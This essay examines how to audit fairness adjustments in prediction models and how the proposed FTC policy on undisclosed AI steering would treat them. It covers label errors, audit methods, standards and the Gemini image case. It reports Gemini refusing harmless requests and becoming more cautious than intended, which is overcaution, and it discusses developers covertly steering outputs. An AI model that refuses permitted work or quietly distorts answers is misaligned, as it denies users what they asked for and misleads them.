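Suppose the auditor had only doctors' diagnoses, which list 16% of group B as seriously ill. Assume that doctors miss some cases but never diagnose a healthy person. The new label raised the average predicted risk in group B from 14% to 20%. The higher figure is closer to the truth if the true rate is above 17%, the midpoint of the two predictions. The true rate is above 17% if doctors catch fewer than 94% of cases (0.16 / 0.94 = 0.17). If outside studies suggest that they catch between 70% and 90%, the auditor can conclude that the change improved the average without knowing the exact rate.

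An audit may not give such a clear answer. *The Fragility of Fairness* looked for three problems in 14 data sets commonly used to test fairness methods: proxy labels, unrepresentative samples, and outside policies that affect the outcome, like the bank's interest rates. Every data set had at least one, and about 60% had all three. In one analysis, allowing up to 5% of the labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing raised the possible gap in error rates to its maximum, so the original fairness result meant almost nothing.

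Measures that compare predictions with outcomes were the most fragile. Demographic parity was the most robust, largely because it ignores outcomes, but for the same reason auditors can't use it to decide whether an adjustment improved accuracy.

A developer can make a sensitivity analysis look reassuring by assuming too much. The researchers analyzed a model they had trained on the COMPAS data and added the assumption that, within each racial group, a reoffender's chance of being caught was unrelated to anything else about them. That assumption alone narrowed their estimate of the share of reoffenders the model missed from a range to a single number. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and then adding more, so that everyone can see which ones produce the result.

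### Errors that cancel out

The hospital's new score has an average error of zero in both groups, but large errors in opposite directions can also average to zero, as they did in the care-management re-audit. Modenesi and colleagues developed the method behind that re-audit, published in November 2026, to find where a model is wrong and for whom.

The auditors first split the data at random, with 40% for building models if needed, 30% for discovering groups of similar cases, and 30% for the audit. If records from the same hospital may resemble each other, they put all of that hospital's records in the same part.

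To find similar cases, they train a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict the outcome. Two patients count as similar if many trees sort them into the same final branch. The trees mostly split on features that help predict the outcome, so patients who differ only in irrelevant ways tend to stay together. An algorithm links each patient to about 30 of the most similar others and divides the resulting network into "pockets". A second, simpler map groups patients by the features that matter most in a linear model, which helps when errors follow one strong predictor. Neither map uses race or any model's errors, so auditors can compare several models on the same pockets.

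The auditor then assigns the audit cases to pockets and calculates two quantities in each one:

μ = average of (prediction − outcome)

δ = μ for the group under study − μ for the comparison group

A positive μ means the model's predictions are too high in that pocket. If δ is not zero, the model treats similar cases from the two groups differently. The care-management re-audit used these two quantities to divide the racial gap into its two parts.

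Keeping the discovery and audit samples separate matters because a pocket picked for its strange outcomes would look strange again in the same data. Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Modenesi and colleagues widen all the confidence intervals together so that the chance of any false alarm stays near 5%. They also list the pockets with too few cases to test, because a wide interval that includes zero is not evidence of accuracy.

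Modenesi and colleagues applied the method to APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care. Across 40 American hospitals, it predicted 11.0% mortality, and 8.1% of patients died. In a low-risk pocket containing half of the stays, it predicted 5.4% against an actual 2.4%. In a moderate-risk pocket, it predicted 5.7% against an actual 5.4%, and the audit detected no error. Lowering every prediction to fix the average could have made the predictions for the moderate-risk pocket less accurate. They call this analysis exploratory because they added it after looking at the audit data.

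Simulations with planted errors tested whether the audit could locate them. When the errors affected one demographic group, the audit did better than the strongest alternative way of grouping cases in 15 of 17 scenarios. When they affected everyone in a region of the data, it beat all the alternatives in 12 of 15 scenarios if the errors were small, but in only 8 if they were large. Even when it beat the alternatives, it often located the errors only partly. Where small errors cancelled out overall, it scored between 0.45 and 0.62 on a scale where 1 means finding exactly the affected cases. An ordinary check of the overall average almost never detected a problem in those scenarios.

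The audit performed badly when the error depended on something unrelated to the outcome. A faulty scanner could cause this kind of error if its patients were no sicker than other patients. In one such scenario, the audit scored 0.43, while a method for detecting the model's errors directly scored 0.75. The audit also did poorly when the error affected only very high or only very low values of a feature that raised risk at both extremes. With 150 groups of related records, it raised false alarms about local errors in 9.1% of runs, well above the intended 5%.

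*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) takes the more direct approach. Its "unfairness tree" repeatedly splits patients on the characteristic along which predictions and outcomes differ most, and it can estimate what would have happened without treatment. Neher and Wolfson applied it to six models that predict death after a heart attack and found that performance differed by age, sex, blood pressure and severity of heart failure. Because the groups depend on one model's errors, they are less useful for comparing several versions of a score. An auditor with enough data could run both methods.

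An audit that tests predictions against a recorded outcome cannot detect an error in that outcome. If the nursing programme's auditor had tested predictions against cost, the original score might have passed in every subgroup, and switching to a prediction of illness would have looked like a mistake. More data would have narrowed the confidence intervals without correcting the error, making the wrong answer more convincing.

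### Finding wrong labels without correct ones

Some methods check the training data itself for signs of bad labels. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied images in which people had outlined objects, such as faces or skin lesions. They trained a model on part of the data, applied it to the rest, and flagged places where its confident predictions differed from the human outline. They then compared the rate of suspected errors between groups and checked whether the outlines tended to be too big or too small.

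To test this, they shrank the outlines on some of the women's faces in a set of 30,000 images. The suspected error rate for women was 3.1% with no outlines changed, 9.3% with a quarter changed and 15.0% with half changed. For men it stayed around 3%. But when they shrank every woman's outline, the signal weakened, because the model had learned the error as if it were correct. The method is therefore least reliable when a whole group's labels are wrong in the same way.

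The same experiment shows how faulty labels can make a bad model look better. As the share of altered outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the performance gap between men and women appeared to shrink from 11.4 to 10.0 points, but measured against the original outlines, it grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

A suspected error may be a hard case. In a set of skin lesion images that the team had not yet altered, the suspected error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin. The difference could come from worse outlines or from lesions that are harder to see on darker skin.

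Other methods examine the trained model. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) traces a wrong prediction back to the training examples that influenced it most. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) deals with models that have memorised their wrong labels, so a simple search for surprising labels finds nothing. Its method needs only the model and the training data, and checks 5,000 examples in under half a minute. In one set of tests, it separated wrong labels from right ones with a score of at least 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

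When a condition is under-diagnosed, it may be possible to compare groups without knowing the true rate in either. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) introduces a method called PURPLE for this purpose. Suppose doctors record abuse four times as often in patients with severe injuries as in those with mild ones, and this ratio is the same in both groups. If 10% of group A and 20% of group B have severe injuries, the relative rate of abuse is

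(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) = 1.6 / 1.3 ≈ 1.23

Abuse is about 23% more common in group B, even if doctors there record far fewer of the cases. The calculation assumes that doctors never record abuse that did not happen, that within each group they are equally likely to spot every case, and that the same injuries imply the same chance of abuse in both groups. The second assumption is doubtful here. If doctors notice abuse more easily when the injuries are severe, the true ratio is less than four and the calculation exaggerates the difference.

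An auditor can use these methods to choose which cases to check, but people still have to do the checking. Farahat suggests sorting the cases into ten bands by how likely the label is to be positive, then checking some positive and some negative labels in each band. In the study of remote jobs, checking the first 350 adverts was enough to show which kind of error was distorting the pay estimate, so the remaining checks could focus on that error.

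### Gaps that come from chance

Small groups can make a model look unequal when it isn't. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of the differences between groups are too high on average, because chance variation adds to the real differences. For the variance of a model's performance across groups, the relationship is

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

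Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for each of 100 groups, and the auditor tests it on 50 people from each. The true variance between groups is zero, but the sampling variance of each group's measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. The measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points, and the best and worst groups will typically differ by more than 25 points, so a developer who adjusts the model to close that gap is fitting it to noise.

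Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of the sampling variance. Auditors need a second correction when they calculate a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the sample many times, because each redraw adds more chance variation. In simulations where all groups performed equally, uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true value, but intervals with both corrections contained it more than 99% of the time. Where performance differed, the intervals contained the true value 10% to 15% of the time without the corrections and 93% to 95% of the time with both.

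The corrections changed the conclusion for a model that predicts income from US census data. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by race and age in how many high earners the model found. After correction, the data were also consistent with no difference. That doesn't prove equal performance, and a developer could hide a real difference by splitting people into groups too small for it to be detected. The auditor should choose the groups before seeing the results and report how large a gap could have gone undetected.

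### What existing standards require

Existing standards cover many of these steps, but their lists of remedies mix corrections with value choices. The final draft of the ISO/IEC specification requires organisations to set tolerances for correct results before they evaluate a system, justify those tolerances, and explain any differences between groups. They must also test on separate data and, where appropriate, consider the harm that proxy labels can do. These requirements would have helped the nursing programme.

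The draft's treatment of remedies is less helpful. Its list includes both gathering more representative data and training a model until nobody can tell a person's group from the model's predictions. Gathering such data aims at accuracy, while the training aims at independence from group membership, but the list includes no instruction for developers to record which aim they have. The draft also requires representative training data in most cases, yet suggests "a more even distribution of examples" as a possible treatment for bias. As with the two kinds of reweighting, an even distribution is representative only if the population is evenly distributed too.

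ISO/IEC published the final specification in October 2024. An earlier technical report, which Europe adopted as CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023), describes ways to measure and assess bias. *Standardised bias?* points out that the bias documents Europe has adopted so far are technical recommendations or specifications, not standards.

The November 2026 draft of a forthcoming European standard, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), has a scope that includes bias that is "unwanted" according to the specification of the company that provides or uses the system. If the specification states a target, an auditor can check an adjustment against it. But if its only commitment is to reduce gaps between groups, an adjustment could meet it while making the estimates worse.

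In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes systemic, statistical and human sources of bias and asks organisations to evaluate bias and document the results. The distinction is useful, but it classifies the causes of a problem, not the purpose of the remedy.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the first step of the audit. The European Commission's *Article 10* page lists the data practices that the Act covers for high-risk systems, including stating assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", examining the data for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and taking measures against those biases. The Act's introductory text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that data sets and their labels should be representative and as free of errors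 as possible for the system's intended purpose. A developer could satisfy all of this with corrections, equalising adjustments or both, without saying which changes were corrections and which were adjustments.

These duties don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments published in July 2026 moved the start date for systems in listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date moved to August 2028. The amendments also give more developers and users of AI a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as race or health, to detect and correct bias. Group comparisons like those at the nursing programme often depend on such data. Developers must first consider less sensitive or synthetic data and show that the processing is strictly necessary. The amendments don't require anyone to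 look for bias.

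## Disclosing an adjustment: the legal dispute and language models

The European rules let a developer adjust a system's outputs without recording whether the aim was accuracy or equality. But in July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, proposed treating some adjustments as deceiving consumers if the company does not disclose them. Many public comments on the proposal dispute what "accuracy" means for an AI system and who should decide.

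### From an executive order to a proposed policy

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain how federal consumer law overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that the order singled out Colorado's AI Act as a law that could "force AI models to produce false results". An auditor would need to check whether the outputs were truthful before anyone altered them, because the order's wording assumes they were.

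The FTC published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 7 July, after a 2–0 vote (FTC, 2026). Comments closed on 31 July, and no final version seems to have followed by early December 2026.

Even a final policy statement would not be binding by itself, because in it the FTC would only be explaining how it reads the law. To act against a company, the agency would still have to show that a claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them.

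### What the FTC thinks users expect

The FTC quotes advertising slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" and concludes that AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. The FTC argues that users therefore expect truthful and accurate answers unless they ask for something else, such as fiction, and that a company is likely to deceive them if it steers outputs towards an aim they neither requested nor expect without telling them. Its example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.

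The company's motive makes no difference, so wanting to comply with state law is no defence. The FTC does exempt false answers caused by the limits of the technology, often called hallucinations, but a company that understates how often they happen may still be deceiving people. Spencer Fane (2026), a law firm, adds that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks raise no issue either.

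A company can legally steer its model's outputs if it says so prominently. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and the further the practice departs from what users expect, the more prominent the notice must be. According to the FTC's summary, which Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reprints, the notice must make clear that the company is putting other objectives ahead of those users asked for or would expect.

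There is little evidence of what users believe about how AI systems are trained. The FTC cites a figure that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI outputs without checking them. Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, replies in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that the figure measures reliance, not beliefs about training. He points out that people might rely just as heavily on a system they expect to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC itself accepts that users often expect several objectives at once. Researchers could survey users about what they think a system is trained to do.

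### Colorado's revised law

Colorado's original act, passed in 2024, would have required companies that use AI to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026, and that the governor signed a narrower replacement in May. The new law, Senate Bill 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027.

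The replacement mostly concerns notice. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a company must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, such as a loan or a job. If the decision goes against them, the company must describe the system's role, and they can ask how to correct factual errors in their personal data. They can't demand changes to opinions, predictions or scores. For example, a rejected borrower could get a wrong income figure fixed, which should make the lender's estimate more accurate, but could not insist on a higher score.

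The FTC objects to a different part of the law. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) explains that developers and the companies that use their systems can both be liable under existing anti-discrimination law, in proportion to their fault. The FTC is concerned that a developer who fears being blamed for a customer's discriminatory results will quietly alter the outputs. That is a reasonable guess about incentives, but the same fear could lead a developer to find and fix a faulty label, as in the care-management case. It could also lead the developer to equalise outputs across groups whose recorded rates were already correct, and only this change would make the output less accurate.

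The FTC argues that federal law displaces a state law where the two conflict. Sayyed answers that a company can obey both by following Colorado's law and disclosing what it changed, since the FTC accepts that disclosure prevents deception. Arnold & Porter suggest the possible reply that a state law can be an obstacle to federal law even without a direct conflict, for example by pushing developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. A court would have to decide, and Sayyed expects judges to give little weight to the FTC's opinion on this.

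### Replies to the proposal

Consumer advocates and some companies dispute that reducing bias lowers accuracy. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate, which it says contradicts more than a decade of research. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group, argues that no universal neutral baseline exists and that unadjusted models reproduce the biases in their training data.

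Civil-liberties groups raise a separate objection that would hold even if the FTC were right about accuracy. The digital-rights organisation EFF (2026) and its co-signers argue that the policy would violate the right to free speech by making the agency "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate". The ACLU (2026) also objects to penalising companies for trying to comply with state anti-discrimination laws.

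On the other side, FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people now use them for financial, legal and medical guidance. State Attorneys General (2026) agree with the FTC that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements. Sayyed supports several parts of the proposal, including its treatment of disclosure and its exemption for technical errors.

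Free-market critics doubt that the FTC needs to act or could win. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that competition punishes companies with unreliable systems, and that the claims AI companies actually make may not support a deception case. Competition probably works best against mistakes that users can notice. Someone who asks one question about a disputed subject is unlikely to detect a slant in the answer, though outside testers may find it.

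Sayyed also finds the proposal one-sided. Its examples of improper steering all concern equity or left-wing ideology, while it exempts some safety refusals without analyzing whether they deceive. An undisclosed refusal also turns users away from what they asked for. Sayyed wants one rule for all hidden objectives, or evidence that users expect some of them but not others.

### Which adjustments would the proposal catch?

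The table applies the FTC's test to changes like those in earlier cases, assuming that the company tells nobody.

| Undisclosed conduct | Effect on accuracy | Likely result under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A health app recalibrates its oxygen readings against blood tests | Improves it | Not caught, because users want correct readings |
| A vendor sells a score as a measure of future illness, and changes its label from cost to illness | Improves it | Not caught |
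| A vendor sells the same score as a cost forecast, and makes the same change | Reduces it | Caught |
| A developer reweights accurate records so that every group has the same predicted risk | Reduces it | Caught, if users expect a real risk |
| A vendor sells a score as a measure of future illness, but knowingly keeps the cost label | Leaves the error in place | Unclear, though ordinary rules on false claims might cover it |

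The proposal does reasonably well here. The FTC defines steering as moving away from the user's objective, so a change that brings an output closer to that objective isn't steering, even if it also narrows a gap between groups. The rule that motive doesn't matter should protect such a change even if the developer made it purely to promote equality.

The FTC would need to know which row a case belongs to, and the proposal offers no method for deciding. It doesn't call for a reference measurement or require a company to state its target in advance, and the FTC concedes that the exact line for bias "may be difficult to draw". In its concern about Colorado, the FTC also treats efforts to reduce unequal results as a likely source of distortion. In August, it stopped bringing disparate-impact claims, which allege that a practice harms one group more than another without any intent to discriminate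 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). One of its reasons, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, was that such claims effectively force companies to make decisions based on race. Some companies may respond that way, but an unequal result can also be the first sign of a bad label, as it was with the care-management score.

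The National Consumer Law Center makes the opposite mistake. Removing statistical bias improves accuracy, but equalising groups that really differ doesn't, as the reweighing simulations showed. The Center also overstates the scope of the proposal, which concerns undisclosed steering, not every attempt to reduce bias. But the FTC's rhetoric encourages that reading. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* contrasts the agency's warnings about hidden progressive agendas with its legal analysis, which is mostly about what companies say about their products.

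Sayyed comes closest to a workable rule. He would limit enforcement to what someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided the data it was said to avoid. This would catch a lender that says its model ignores race when it doesn't. It might miss a developer who never says what the model is supposed to predict.

### Outputs with no single target

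Many requests to a language model have no correct answer. Sayyed's examples are advice about a marriage, a persuasive essay and a judgment on a contested historical question. For these, nobody can measure how far an adjustment has moved the output from the truth.

A language model also has no truthful original version that adjustments could distort. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which includes errors, fiction and propaganda. They then tune it, often with people's ratings of its answers, to be more helpful, truthful or cautious. The version before tuning is a good guide to what people write, whether or not it is true. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) accuses the FTC of misunderstanding how companies build these systems, and the criticism seems right on this point.

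Still, many requests do have a target. "What share of US judges are women?" has an answer that anyone can look up, while "Write a story about a judge" leaves the judge's sex to the writer. An auditor has to determine which requests have a target before judging the answers.

### Testing whether a model recognises differences

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests built around this distinction. Most fairness tests reward a model for treating all groups alike. These tests measure whether models also recognise when groups should be treated differently.

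"Fairness through Difference Awareness" calls a test descriptive if facts settle the answers, and normative if the answers depend on values. One descriptive example is that the compulsory US military draft applies to men and not women. A normative example is that calling Muslims "terrorists" may do more harm than calling girls "terrorists". The paper separates both from a third kind of test, which checks only whether a model associates a group with some trait.

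Their suite has eight scenarios and about 16,000 questions. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Two scores summarise the results:

difference awareness = differences correctly recognised / questions that call for a difference

context awareness = differences correctly recognised / all answers that assert a difference

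Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions where there is a difference to recognise and 1,000 where there is none. It correctly recognises a difference in 600 of the first set and wrongly asserts one in 200 of the second. Its difference awareness is 60%, because it recognises 600 of the 1,000 real differences. Its context awareness is 75%, because 600 of the 800 differences it asserts are real. A model that always answered "no difference" would have a difference awareness of zero, but it could do very well on a test that only rewards equal treatment.

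Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that those that did well on existing fairness tests did not always do well on theirs. More capable models were not reliably better at recognising differences. Instructing a model to avoid bias, a common and easy remedy, could make it worse.

If tuning makes a model deny that the draft treats men and women differently, the tuning has introduced a factual error, and reversing it restores accuracy. The question must specify a country, however, because Norway conscripts both sexes. A higher score on the value-based questions means only that the model agrees more often with the answers Wang and colleagues chose. Many people might share those values, but the score does not measure accuracy. An average over all eight scenarios would hide this difference between the factual and value-based questions.

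*Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division using 19 real-world statistics. Its objective questions cover facts about groups, and its subjective questions test whether a model wrongly applies those facts to individuals. For instance, a model should be able to report which sex has the higher unemployment rate without assuming that an unemployed stranger belongs to that sex. Huang and colleagues also prove that their measures of factual accuracy and fairness trade off against each other.

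That second kind of question also involves values. Manski's argument about clinical prediction implies that if a model has to guess and knows nothing else about the stranger, using the group's rate makes the guess slightly more accurate. A developer may be right to prefer the answer "I can't tell" to avoid stereotyping people, but should give that as the reason.

### Google's image generator

In February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, it produced some that showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It also drew America's founders as people of various races and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped it from generating images of people within weeks of launch and restored the feature for some users that August.

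In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the errors. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

The tuning responded to a real fault in image generators. *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (Nicoletti and Bass, Bloomberg, 2023) found that women appeared in only about 3% of the images of a "judge" made by another generator, Stable Diffusion, although they made up 34% of US judges. If the target is the actual makeup of US judges, raising the share of women from 3% to 34% across many images corrects an error. Raising it to 50% goes past that target to show men and women equally.

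A user who types "a judge" hasn't specified a country, and in France most judges are women. No population figure can settle what that user should see, so someone has to choose. Raghavan justified Google's choice by saying that its users around the world would probably not want every picture of a football player or a dog walker to show the same ethnicity. That is a sensible reason, but it is about what people want to see and doesn't provide a measured share for the pictures to match. Google's tuning for open requests was therefore a chosen depiction that also countered a known error. In the case of the soldiers, the request already specified what to show, and the tuning made the pictures less accurate.

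A later experiment suggests that developers can avoid much of this damage. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Wan, Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 on 756 fact-checked historical cases. Adding an instruction to show diverse people made the pictures more varied but less historically accurate. When a language model first recalled or looked up who had taken part in the event and added this to the request, accuracy improved significantly and the pictures stayed diverse.

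The episode is also hard to classify under the FTC's distinction between steering and technical error. Google chose to show a range of people, but did not intend to do so in pictures of Nazi soldiers. A regulator could call the result deliberate steering or a malfunction, and only the first would count as deception under the proposal. If Google had told users that it varied the people in its pictures, they would have understood what had happened, whichever label was correct.

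### What a useful disclosure contains

Arnold & Porter ask whether it would be enough for a company to state that its outputs are designed to comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law. It shouldn't be enough, because such a statement gives a reason for some change without saying what the change was, how large it was or whom it affected. The table shows what two fuller disclosures might contain, the first for the lower threshold in the nursing programme and the second for an imaginary image generator.

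| Item | Nursing programme | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Serious illness within a year | None for open requests; the historical record for historical ones |
| Reason | To select the same share of ill patients in both groups, not to improve the estimates | To show a range of people when the user hasn't specified any |
| Size | A threshold of 15% instead of 20% for group B | Women appear in 50% of pictures of judges instead of 3% |
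| Evidence | Medical examinations of 1,000 patients from each group | A count of 1,000 test pictures |
| Groups affected | 200 more places per 1,000 patients in B; none for patients in A with the same risk | Men appear less often |
| Unadjusted output | Each patient's risk, and the decision at 20% | The same request without the added instruction |

The reason given for an adjustment needs the most care. The hospital's wording rules out accuracy as the aim, so readers won't mistake the lower threshold for a correction. If a company claims to have corrected an error, its evidence should include the reference measurement and the error before and after the change. If it has no reference measurement, it should say that the effect on accuracy is unknown.

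Factual entries also lower the legal risk. Sayyed warns that the US government can generally compel companies to disclose only "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A requirement that companies call their own products "ideological" would probably fail that test, but a threshold of 15% is a fact that supporters and opponents of the policy can both accept.

Making the disclosure prominent is a separate problem, because few people will read six entries before asking a chatbot a question. A short notice beside the output could give the target and the reason, with a link to the rest. Hospitals and other business customers need the full version. They may also tune the model further themselves, and Arnold & Porter note that the FTC has not made clear how disclosure should work when they do.

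The unadjusted output lets people check the effect of a change, but a company sometimes has good reason to withhold it. An answer from a chatbot without safety training might help someone build a weapon, and unadjusted figures for a very small group could identify a patient. Disclosure also doesn't make an adjustment lawful. An American employer that openly adds points to applicants' test scores because of their race still breaks the 1991 ban.

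For a language model, the closest thing to an unadjusted output is often its answer to the same request without the company's hidden instructions. Showing the instructions alone would also help. OpenAI's programming interface for DALL-E 3 returned the rewritten request with each picture, so software developers could see whether the system had added anything about a person's race or sex.
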